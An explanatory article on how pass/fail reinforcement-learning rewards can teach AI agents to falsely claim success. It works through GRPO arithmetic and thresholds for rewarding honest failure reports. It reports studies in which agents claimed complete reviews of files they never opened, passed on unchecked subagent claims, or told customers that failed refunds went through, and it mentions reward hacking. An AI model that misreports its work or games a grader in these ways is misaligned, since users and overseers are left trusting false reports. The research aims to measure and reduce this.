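# Pass/fail rewards and false claims of success by AI agents

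## How agents are trained on pass/fail results, and the ways a run can end

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. It finishes with a message about what it has done. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks have a pass/fail score, or reward, which is 1 if a grader accepts the result and 0 if it does not.

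A pass/fail reward gives no credit for the message "I could not do this" and full credit for a wrong result that the grader accepts. This seems to create an incentive to claim success whatever happened. The strength of the incentive depends on how often the grader errs and how well the agent can judge its own work.

### Agents, tasks and graders

A language model by itself only produces text. A program called a harness, or scaffold, turns it into an agent by giving it instructions, executing the tool calls it writes and returning the results. For this reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats the model and harness as one unit. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the closing message, and a transcript is the full record of a run.

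Barber and Denain describe how the training works in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them. A task consists of a prompt and a grader. It takes place in an environment, which consists of the actions the model can take and whatever those actions affect. In one of their examples, the environment is a code repository with a bug. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website. The agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the grader checks the final answer. Training then uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

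Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training in which a program can check the model's responses. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives the usual formal statement. The reward is $r(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the model's response, and training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. (Many recent recipes drop the penalty.) *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant way of applying reinforcement learning to language models and attributes this to the simplicity of the signal.

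The response $y$ includes the closing message, but the check usually doesn't examine it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent may end its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A coding grader likewise runs the tests and checks which ones pass. Some graders, however, are language models working from a written list of criteria, and others are people. Both kinds may read the whole transcript. In the guide's customer-support example, a model-based grader assesses whether the agent explained the resolution clearly, alongside a check that the refund went through. But a grader that scores the clarity of an explanation doesn't necessarily score whether it is true.

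Graders also make mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even when a fixed program does the checking, an incorrect solution can pass, for example because the tests are weak. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to "reward hacking", in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task, as the most important quality of a training environment. One described models that look up the solution in later versions of the same code repository. Another said that a grader needs many rounds of revision before it is reliable.

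### Four endings of a run

With a claim of success that can be true or false, and a grader that can accept or reject it, the endings that matter here are these:

| The work | The agent's closing message | The grader | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Claims success | Accepts | 1 |
| Wrong | Claims success | Accepts | 1 |
| Wrong | Claims success | Rejects | 0 |
| Wrong or unfinished | Admits failure | Finds nothing to accept | 0 |

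The reward separates the first two rows from the last two. A user would group them differently, since an accepted false claim is probably the worst of the four outcomes for anyone who relies on the work. After an honest failure report, the user at least knows to look again or try something else.

Real runs can end in other ways too. A grader sometimes rejects correct work. Anthropic's guide, for example, mentions tasks whose tests look for a script at a file path that the instructions never gave. An agent can also fail without saying anything about it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, count these silent failures separately from false claims of success. Under a pass/fail reward, rejected correct work and silent failures both earn 0.

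The zero in the last row does not apply to every agent that admits doubt. If the checker runs the tests and ignores the message, an agent that leaves a doubtful patch in place and writes "I am not sure this works" still gets 1 when the tests pass. The admission lowers the reward when it replaces the attempt, as when the agent answers "I don't know" or undoes its edits and hands the task back. It can also lower the reward when a person or a model reads the message and marks the work down for it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the admission replaces the attempt. It describes standard training as sorting every run into success or error, so a run in which the agent stops in an orderly way counts as an error.

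### Guesses and bluffs

A false claim of success can have two quite different causes. Suppose an agent has to repair a function that converts times between time zones.

In one run the agent finds the likely cause and rewrites four lines, but the test suite needs a database that the environment lacks, so the tests won't start. The agent writes "Fixed the time-zone bug." This is a guess. The patch may well be right, and nothing in the transcript settles the matter either way. In another run the tests do start, and after several rewrites three of the twenty still fail. The agent writes "Fixed the time-zone bug, all tests pass." This is a bluff, because the evidence against the claim stands in the agent's own transcript a few lines further up. (To say that an agent "knows" it has failed means no more than this here: the agent has good evidence of failure in front of it.)

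Both agents could have written an honest message. The first could have said that it changed four lines but could not test them, and the second that three tests still failed.

Arora and colleagues print some reasoning from models trained on mathematics problems with a plain pass/fail reward, and it includes openly labelled guesses. One model, stuck on a geometry problem, tries a point at the centre of a square, finds that this gives the wrong number of triangles, and ends with "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." A grader that compares final answers receives only the "1", without the reasoning that shows it was a guess.

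A claim's average reward is $q$, the probability that the grader accepts it. For a guess, $q$ includes the chance that the work is right, while for a bluff it is almost entirely the chance that the grader errs. In the time-zone example, the bluff earns 1 if the grader runs only some of the twenty tests and skips the three that fail. Giving up always earns 0, so on average a claim never earns less than an admission of failure, and it earns more whenever $q$ is above 0. Arora and colleagues conclude that an attempt with a small chance of success is better than a safe fallback when only success is rewarded. In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) makes the same argument about training on mathematics problems, where declining to answer always scores zero. The reward an honest failure report would need to change this comparison depends on $q$.

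### From rewards to learning: one group of eight attempts

A common training algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an attempt should go, then compares the result with that prediction. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of attempts at the same task (64 per question in the original experiments) and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. An attempt's score relative to the group is called its advantage. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with others at the same prompt.

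Suppose the grader accepts two of a group of eight attempts at the time-zone task, and one of those two is wrong. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25.

| Number of attempts | Ending | Reward | Advantage (reward minus 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right work, success claimed | 1 | +0.75 |
| 1 | False claim, accepted | 1 | +0.75 |
| 4 | False claims, rejected | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Honest failure reports | 0 | −0.25 |

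Training reinforces the accepted false claim as much as the real success, and discourages the two honest reports as much as the four false claims that the grader rejected. This form of GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. The sentence "all tests pass" at the end of the accepted false run therefore gets +0.75, as does the code above it, while "three tests still fail" in an honest report gets −0.25.

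These round numbers come from a simplified version of GRPO. The original also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the eight rewards differ. Here that is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed dropping the division, and its variant, "Dr. GRPO", gives the +0.75 and −0.25 in the table. Both versions reward the same attempts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) scores failures as −1 instead of 0. This makes the average −0.5 and doubles the undivided advantages to +1.5 and −0.5, but the honest report and the caught bluff still get the same advantage.

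The division does matter for hard tasks, though. Liu and colleagues object to it because it gives extra weight to questions on which almost all attempts fail or almost all succeed. If the grader accepts one attempt in eight, that attempt's advantage after division is about 2.6. If it accepts one in 64, the advantage is about 7.9. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to have a pass rate of at least about 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. On a task that hard, a single accepted false claim may be the only behaviour that training reinforces, and the original GRPO reinforces it strongly.

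Liu and colleagues found a second bias, based on length. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt, so it penalizes a long failed attempt less per token than a short one. It therefore discourages an agent that stops early and admits failure more, per token, than one that continues for pages and ends with a false claim of success that the grader catches. Dr. GRPO also removes this bias.

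### Where the argument stops

Bluffing has an advantage only if the grader might accept the false claim. If the grader never errs and the agent has clear evidence that it failed, $q$ is 0, and a bluff and an honest failure report both earn 0. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages honesty, so pass/fail rewards don't always teach models to lie.

Better graders remove the reward for bluffing, but even a perfect grader leaves the reward for guessing unchanged. The agent that could not run its tests may have written a correct patch, and if it did, a perfect grader will accept it.

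Training also applies no pressure in either direction when every attempt in a group fails. If the grader is perfect and the task is beyond the model's reach, all eight rewards are 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0, whatever the model wrote in its closing messages. Some training methods discard such groups. DAPO, for example, discards every group whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

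In a group with both passes and failures, training might favour claims of success over honest reports of failure even if the grader catches every false claim. If the example had no accepted false claim, the grader would accept one real success and reject five false claims and two honest reports. The average reward would be 0.125, so the real success would get +0.875 and every other attempt −0.125. Each honest report would still do as badly as each rejected false claim. But the six claims of success, including the real one, would total +0.25, while the two honest reports would total −0.25. Admissions of failure occur only in failed attempts, so in a mixed group they always get a negative score. A model that has learned to tell its successes from its failures could keep the two kinds of message separate, but one that hasn't might drift towards claiming success because those claims do better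 overall.

Feng and colleagues looked for this effect in small models that they trained on an arithmetic puzzle with an exact checker and a reward for success alone. In all 517 mixed groups examined, the credit counted against failure reports, as it must given how credit is calculated. It is much less certain that this changed the models' behaviour. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, excluding the words of the report from this penalty raised the share of failures that the models reported by 0.19 on average. Three larger follow-ups, with 15 to 20 pairs each, detected no change in that average.

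## A worked calculation: how much an honest failure report must earn

A trainer can make honest failure reports more attractive in two ways. The first is to give an agent that admits failure an honesty reward, $h$, instead of 0. The second is to subtract a penalty, $L$, whenever the grader rejects a claim of success. An accepted claim still earns 1. The calculation of how large $h$ or $L$ has to be starts from a 1970 rule about when a machine should decline to answer. The figures for the agents below are illustrative, not measurements.

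### Chow's rule and the basic comparison

A claim of success earns 1 with probability $q$, the chance that the grader accepts it, and loses $L$ with probability $1-q$, so on average it earns $q-(1-q)L$. An honest failure report earns $h$ for certain. Honesty therefore pays better when

$$h > q - (1-q)L.$$

Under a plain pass/fail reward, $h$ and $L$ are both 0, so the condition becomes $0 > q$, which is never true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made the same point about exam-style grading in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

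The inequality is a version of a rule for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for when a classifier should decline to name a category. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues state the rule with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, $c$ for declining, and 0 for a right answer. If the most likely category has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty for answering is 0.3, so the classifier should decline when $c$ is below 0.3. In general, it should decline when the probability of the most likely category is at most $1-c$.

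Subtracting each cost from 1 turns the costs into rewards: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $1-c$ for declining. So Chow's rule is the inequality above with $h = 1-c$ and $L = 0$. But unlike the classifier's score, which depends on the truth, the agent's score depends on what the grader accepts.

### One coding agent, with and without clear evidence

The agent from the previous section has to repair a time-zone function. Suppose its grader accepts 20% of wrong patches, so the false-acceptance rate $f$ is 0.2. Some false acceptance is hard to avoid because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, as Bottman and Oblomkov point out in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers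 as correct, even in mathematics.

In the run where three of the twenty tests fail, the agent knows that the patch is wrong, so $q = f = 0.2$. Without a penalty, the bluff earns 0.2 on average, so $h$ must exceed 0.2. If an honest report earns nothing, the bluff must earn less than 0 on average. This requires $0.2 - 0.8L < 0$, so $L$ must exceed 0.25.

In the run where the tests would not start, suppose the agent gives its patch a 50% chance of being right, and the grader accepts every right patch. Then $q$ is 0.5 plus 0.5 × 0.2 for wrong patches that the grader accepts, which makes 0.6. With no penalty, $h$ must exceed 0.6. With no reward for an honest report, $L$ must exceed 1.5. The reward and penalty can also be combined. With $L = 1$, a claim of success earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so any $h$ above 0.2 is enough.

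An honest report must therefore earn a much larger reward to make an agent admit doubt than to make it admit a failure it can see. A reward of 0.3 without a penalty would remove the incentive for this bluff but leave the incentive to guess. Some trainers might accept that, since half of the guessed patches work, but the agent would still tell the user "Fixed the time-zone bug" when nobody had run the code.

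Setting $q$ equal to $f$ also assumes that the agent's wrong patch is a typical wrong patch, which may not be true. Suppose the grader runs only seventeen of the twenty tests, and the agent can see that the three it fails are the three left out. Then $q$ is 1, and the inequality becomes $h > 1$ whatever the penalty, because the grader never rejects the claim and so never applies the penalty. No reasonable reward or penalty can make an honest report earn more than a false claim that is certain to pass, so the only remedy is a better grader.

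### The same comparison inside a training group

Average payoffs set the direction in which training pushes. Bottman and Oblomkov work this out for GRPO without division by the standard deviation, where one kind of answer has a sure payoff and the other an uncertain one. In every group that contains both kinds, the expected push favours the kind with the higher average payoff.

The earlier group of eight attempts had two accepted claims (one of them false), four rejected claims and two honest failure reports. The six claims received an average reward of 2/6, or about 0.33, so the honest reports do better if $h$ is above that. With $h = 0.5$, the group's average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Each honest report now has an advantage of +0.125 instead of −0.25, each rejected claim has −0.375, and each accepted claim has +0.625, including the false one. Training therefore still reinforces a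 bluff that is accepted. Bluffing now does worse on average than reporting failure honestly, but training must include enough rejected bluffs for that average to take effect.

Rewarding honest failure reports also gives training a signal in groups where every attempt fails, which a plain pass/fail reward does not. If honest reports earn even 0.1, they score higher than the false claims in their group and get a positive advantage. With $f = 0$ and clear evidence of failure, the lower limit on $h$ is 0, so any positive reward is enough.

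This calculation covers one kind of task at a time. In practice, an update on one task also changes the model's behaviour on others, which is one reason the thresholds researchers measure in training don't always match the calculated ones.

### A penalty and a payment set the same threshold

Rearranging the inequality gives the acceptance probability at which a claim starts to pay better than an admission. This confidence threshold is

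$$t = \frac{h+L}{1+L}.$$

With partial credit alone, $t = h$, and with a penalty alone, $t = L/(1+L)$. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat a penalty of $L$ as equivalent to giving $L/(1+L)$ credit for abstaining. For example, a test that deducts 3 points for an error and a test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" both make it worth answering only above 75% confidence.

| Penalty with no payment | Payment with no penalty | A claim pays better when $q$ is above |
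|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The payment and penalty schemes are equivalent because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice is best. The payment scheme at 75% gives 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.75 from each reward and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the penalty scheme. Bottman and Oblomkov convert in the other direction by adding the penalty to every payoff, so a scheme with no payment and a penalty of $\lambda$ becomes one that pays $\lambda$ for abstaining and $1+\lambda$ for a right answer. For a model that is right with probability $p$ when it answers, the break-even penalty is $p/(1-p)$, which they identify as Chow's rule. One of their models answered about 70%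 of its grade-school mathematics problems correctly, so its break-even penalty is about 2.3.

The two schemes are also equivalent under GRPO, except for scale. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. In the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the penalty scheme with $L = 3$ produces advantages four times as large as the scheme that rewards an honest failure report with 0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages identical.

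That division also moves the threshold. Suppose that in a group of two attempts, one agent claims success and the other admits failure, with $L = 3$ and $h = 0$. If the grader accepts the claim, the rewards are 1 and 0. If it rejects the claim, they are −3 and 0. The claim's advantage before division is +0.5 or −1.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5 or 1.5, so the advantage after division is +1 or −1. A penalty of 3 therefore counts as much as a penalty of 0.1 would. Training favours the claim whenever $q$ is above 0.5, although the penalty was meant to set the threshold at 0.75. Bottman and Oblomkov note that in larger groups, the size of the shift depends on the group's size and on how success rates vary between tasks.

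A stated threshold can also differ from the real one because it applies to $q$, the chance that the grader accepts the work. A grader that sometimes accepts wrong work makes $q$ higher than the chance that the work is right. If the grader accepts wrong work 20% of the time ($f = 0.2$) and the threshold is 0.75, claiming success has a higher expected reward than reporting failure once the work has about a 69% chance of being right, since 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.2 is about 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the figure falls to 37.5%. A trainer who wants a particular level of reliability has to set the threshold above that level to allow for the grader's errors.

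The equivalence also assumes that every run ends in either a claim of success or an admission of failure, which leaves out silent failures. If silence earns 0, a scheme that only penalizes false claims gives the agent no incentive to report a failure, because an honest report also earns 0. A scheme that only rewards honest reports does, because silence earns less than a report. The choice between the two schemes therefore matters for agents, unlike in an exam, where a blank and an "I don't know" mean the same thing.

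### Paying only for accurate failure reports

The rule so far gives $h$ to any agent that reports failure, so an agent could leave a working patch in place, report that it failed, and still receive $h$. A stricter rule gives $h$ only when the agent reports failure and the work is wrong.

Suppose for now that the grader is exact, and let $p$ be the chance that the work is right. A claim of success earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average. A failure report now earns $h$ only in the share $1-p$ of cases where the work is wrong, so its average is $(1-p)h$. Honesty pays better when $(1-p)h > p-(1-p)L$, which simplifies to

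$$p < \frac{h+L}{1+h+L}.$$

For the same $h$ and $L$, this threshold is lower than the one for paying any admission:

| $h$ | $L$ | Any admission earns $h$: admitting pays when $p$ is below | Only accurate reports earn $h$: admitting pays when $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Without a penalty, and with $h$ no higher than 1, the threshold under the stricter rule can't rise above one half. At $h = 1$, the agent earns 1 for a correct verdict on its own work and 0 for a wrong one, so its best choice is whichever verdict is more likely to be correct. A trainer who wants the agent to claim success only when it is at least 60% sure therefore needs a penalty as well as a reward for accurate failure reports. A reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 1 for false claims of success set the threshold at 60%.

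Raising $h$ above 1 would also lift the threshold past one half, but it would make an honestly reported failure worth more than a success, so an agent that could repair the function would earn more by breaking it and saying so. Chow's framework rules this out from the start. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) states the usual ordering of penalties, in which an error has the largest, declining a smaller one, and a right answer the smallest. For rewards, this means $h$ lies between $-L$ and 1.

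If the grader isn't exact, the formula still holds with $q$ in place of $p$, since the grader's verdict now decides whether a failure report counts as accurate. The grader's errors therefore raise the required $h$ further. When the agent knows that its patch is wrong and $f = 0.2$, a bluff earns 1 in a fifth of cases, and an honest report earns nothing in those same cases because the grader passes the work. So $h$ must exceed 0.25 instead of 0.2. For the unsure agent with $q = 0.6$, $h + L$ must exceed 1.5, which is impossible without a penalty if $h$ is at most 1.

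The stricter rule also works badly for some honest messages. "I changed four lines but could not test them" is true whether or not the patch works. If this message earns a reward only when the patch turns out to be wrong, the reward depends on luck, and over many runs the rule rewards the agent for sounding more certain than its evidence allows. For an agent that often can't check its work, rewarding any honest admission of doubt may be better, despite the risk that the agent admits doubt too often.

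### Why the payment also has an upper limit

An accuracy requirement doesn't stop an agent from giving up without trying. If the agent reads the task, does nothing and reports that the function is still broken, the report is accurate and earns $h$. Chow's classifier doesn't have this problem, because it already has its probabilities when it decides whether to answer. An agent has to do the work first, and doing so can lower its reward, for example when the reward includes a deduction for length or time.

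Let $k$ be the cost of an attempt, in units of reward, and $a$ the chance that the attempt succeeds. Assume that the agent can see its own result and reports it truthfully. Trying earns 1 with probability $a$ and $h$ otherwise, minus the cost, which makes $a+(1-a)h-k$. Giving up at once earns $h$. The difference between them is $a(1-h)-k$, so trying pays better only while

$$h < 1-\frac{k}{a}.$$

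An attempt raises the agent's reward from $h$ to 1 with probability $a$, so it is worth making only if the expected gain, $a(1 - h)$, is at least $k$. With $a = 0.3$ and $k = 0.06$, $h$ can be at most $1 - 0.06/0.3 = 0.8$.

Combined with the lower limit, this gives the coding agent four strategies. The table below covers the case where there is no penalty, any admission of failure earns a reward, and the grader accepts an untouched function as often as any other wrong result.

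| Strategy | $h = 0$ | $h = 0.5$ | $h = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, then report the result truthfully | 0.24 | **0.59** | 0.87 |
| Try, then claim success whatever happened | **0.38** | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Give up at once and admit it | 0 | 0.5 | **0.9** |
| Claim success without trying | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At $h = 0$ the best strategy is to try and then always claim success. At 0.5 it is to try and then tell the truth, and at 0.9 it is to give up immediately. The truthful strategy is best for any $h$ between 0.2 and 0.8. But near the top of this range it is only slightly better than giving up, and some models learn to give up when trainers reward it too generously.

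The upper limit is lower for harder tasks. With the same deduction of 0.06 for effort, it is about 0.93 for a task that the agent completes 90% of the time and 0.4 for one that it completes 10% of the time. At a 6% success rate the limit is 0, so admitting failure for no reward does as well as trying. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees accepted pass rates lower than this, at 2 to 3%. If a single reward for admitting failure applies to a whole set of tasks, it has to be below the limit for the hardest task that the trainer still wants the agent to attempt. If there is no deduction for effort, $k$ is 0 and the limit is 1, though the expected gain from trying a task with a 3% success rate is still very small.

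A penalty lowers the upper limit only if the grader sometimes rejects correct work. Otherwise, a truthful agent that can see its result is never penalized. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of correct patches and $L = 1$. A real success then earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average instead of 1, and the upper limit falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With $L = 9$, a real success earns nothing on average, so an agent that knows its patch is correct has no reason to say so.

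The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can tell whether it succeeded. Suppose that it never learns anything from an attempt. With $a = 0.3$ and $f = 0.2$, every claim then has the same $q$ of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Admitting doubt after an attempt earns more than claiming success only if $h$ is above 0.44, while making the attempt and claiming success beats giving up only if $h$ is below 0.44 − 0.06 = 0.38. No value of $h$ meets both conditions, so an agent that can't judge its work at all will either bluff or give up.

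Most agents are somewhere in between. Suppose 15% of attempts end in a success that the agent can verify, 55% in a visible failure, and 30% in a patch that the agent is unsure about, and that half of these doubtful patches are right. The overall success rate is still 30%. For the agent to admit its doubts, $h$ must exceed 0.6, as in the earlier example. But an agent that admits all its doubts earns the full reward only in the 15% of runs with verified success, so the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.06/0.15, which is also 0.6. No value of $h$ satisfies both limits. A penalty of 1 reduces the lower limit to 0.2, which opens a range of workable values.

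### The limits together, and what a trainer can measure

The table below lists the limits for the coding agent, with $f = 0.2$, $a = 0.3$ and $k = 0.06$. It assumes that any admission of failure earns the reward and that the grader accepts all correct work.

| What the agent can tell after an attempt | Penalty $L$ | $h$ must be above | $h$ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always whether the work is right (general formula) | $L$ | $f-(1-f)L$ | $1-k/a$ |
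| Always whether the work is right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Always whether the work is right | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Unsure in 30% of attempts | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 (no value works) |
| Unsure in 30% of attempts | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.44 | 0.38 (no value works) |

The trainer chooses $h$ and $L$, and also sets $k$ if it is an explicit deduction for length or time. Measuring the false-acceptance rate $f$ requires an audit, in which people or a stronger checker re-examine a sample of results. $f$ is the share of wrong results that the grader accepts, which differs from the share of accepted results that are wrong. Suppose the grader accepts 600 of 1,000 results, and an audit of 120 accepted ones finds 20 wrong. That suggests about 100 of the 600 are wrong. If all 400 rejected results are wrong too, there are 500 wrong results and $f$ is 100/500, or 0.2, although only 17% of accepted results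 are wrong. The trainer would need to repeat the audit during training, because training reinforces whatever wrong results the grader accepts.

The success rate $a$ follows from the pass rate and $f$. If the agent always claims success, the grader accepts 44% of the claims, and $f = 0.2$, then $a$ is (0.44 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.3.

A trainer can measure how often an agent's claims pass on average, but can't directly measure how confident the agent was that a particular patch would pass when it wrote its closing message. If the trainer asks the agent to state its confidence as a number, the reward can distort that statement too. Bottman and Oblomkov contrast their tasks with earlier work on abstention, where the threshold applies to a confidence that nobody can observe. In their tasks, the honest answer comes with evidence that a checker can test, such as an input that makes a faulty program fail,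 so the relevant probability is a success rate that they can measure before training.

The agent only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe about Chow's rule, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The agent doesn't have to state a probability either, because reinforcement learning responds to how often the grader actually accepts claims. But training can only separate runs that the model can tell apart. If the model can't distinguish its sound patches from its broken ones, it gives both the same closing message, and the reward for that message is an average over the two.

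Errors in confidence also weaken the case for a single threshold. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, note that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly. They give an example in which a classifier's estimates are too high for one category and too low for another, so no single threshold produces the right decisions for both. They propose a separate threshold for each category. In a test on satellite-type images of farmland with five kinds of ground cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule when the classifier declined to classify up to 20% of cases. The test probably overstates the advantage, because they tuned the thresholds on the test data and their method had more thresholds to tune. Similarly, an agent that is overconfident about database code and too cautious about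 web pages would need a different reward or penalty for each kind of task.

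## AI agents that report success on unfinished work

In 2026, several groups, including AI companies, checked agents' closing messages against the transcripts of their runs. The rates of false claims they found range from well under 1% to over 90%, mostly because the groups divided by different totals. Some divided by all tasks, some by failed tasks only, and one by the unfinished runs of tasks it had designed to require a lot of reading. None of the groups compared models whose training differed only in the reward, so there is much better evidence for the rates than for their cause.

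### File reviews with unread files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs. Each job was to write a one-page brief on a set of files in which the researchers had planted defects.

| Job | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
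| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Go/no-go decision on a payments release | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof step is wrong |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while it fails |

The files for any one job fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of each of the eight proprietary models, so those agents could have read every file. The proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the other four models, which have openly available weights, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts did not pressure the agents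 to cheat, and they included a request for each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

A program checked which files an agent had read by searching the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. The test was lenient, since a file counted as touched if even one such line had reached the agent. A language model then read the agent's final message, its report and the list of untouched files, and judged whether the agent had falsely claimed a complete review, left the gap unmentioned, or admitted it. Smyth and colleagues ran this judge eight times on every incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had made a false claim or only left the gap unmentioned.

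In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have finished; in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The study counts both false claims and omissions as misleading the user, for a total of 80.4%. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some of the false claims were extreme, as when Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were accurate word for word but still misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had received text from only 136 of them. Some reports were honest. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap in its report.

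An agent that claims a complete review after opening 1 of 240 files has clear evidence that its review is incomplete, so its claim is a bluff in the sense used here. An agent that has opened 175 of 221 files might have lost count. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so losing count probably doesn't explain many of the false claims.

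Other false claims look more like mistakes. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off on it. The model approved the proof, restating the faulty step in its correct form, and then said it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers cautiously suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete. Their rate was higher partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hard to find.

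These rates don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in agent work generally. The researchers made the jobs more demanding because smaller and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce it. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### The same reviews with subagents

Many agents can delegate parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, which report back. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave the same five jobs to six models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the luna, terra and sol versions of GPT-5.6. They required delegation in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600.

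| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reviews | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 81% | 94% |
| Range of that share across the six models | 61–96% | 83–100% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46% | 31% |

Of the reviews that stayed incomplete despite delegation, 83–100% were misleading, depending on the model. The 83% is for Claude Opus 5, which left only six reviews incomplete, five of them misleading. Delegation lowered the total number of misleading reviews by a third because it produced more complete ones. When reviews were still incomplete, the Claude models disclosed the gaps less often than they did without delegation. Nearly all of the GPT models' incomplete reviews were already misleading without delegation.

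One possible reason agents report success on unfinished work is that the main agent sees only what its subagents send back. If a subagent skips four files and reports that it has finished, the main agent's claim that the review is complete is closer to an unchecked assumption than a deliberate deception. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

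### Counts from other tasks and from the companies

False claims are also common when agents fail at customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents change bookings, issue refunds and fix phone problems for simulated customers, and a program checks the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 36% of these, or about 6% of all runs, they ended by claiming success, for example by telling the customer that a refund had gone through. Another 44% of the failed runs ended with an honest failure report or a handover to a person, and the rest were unclear. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

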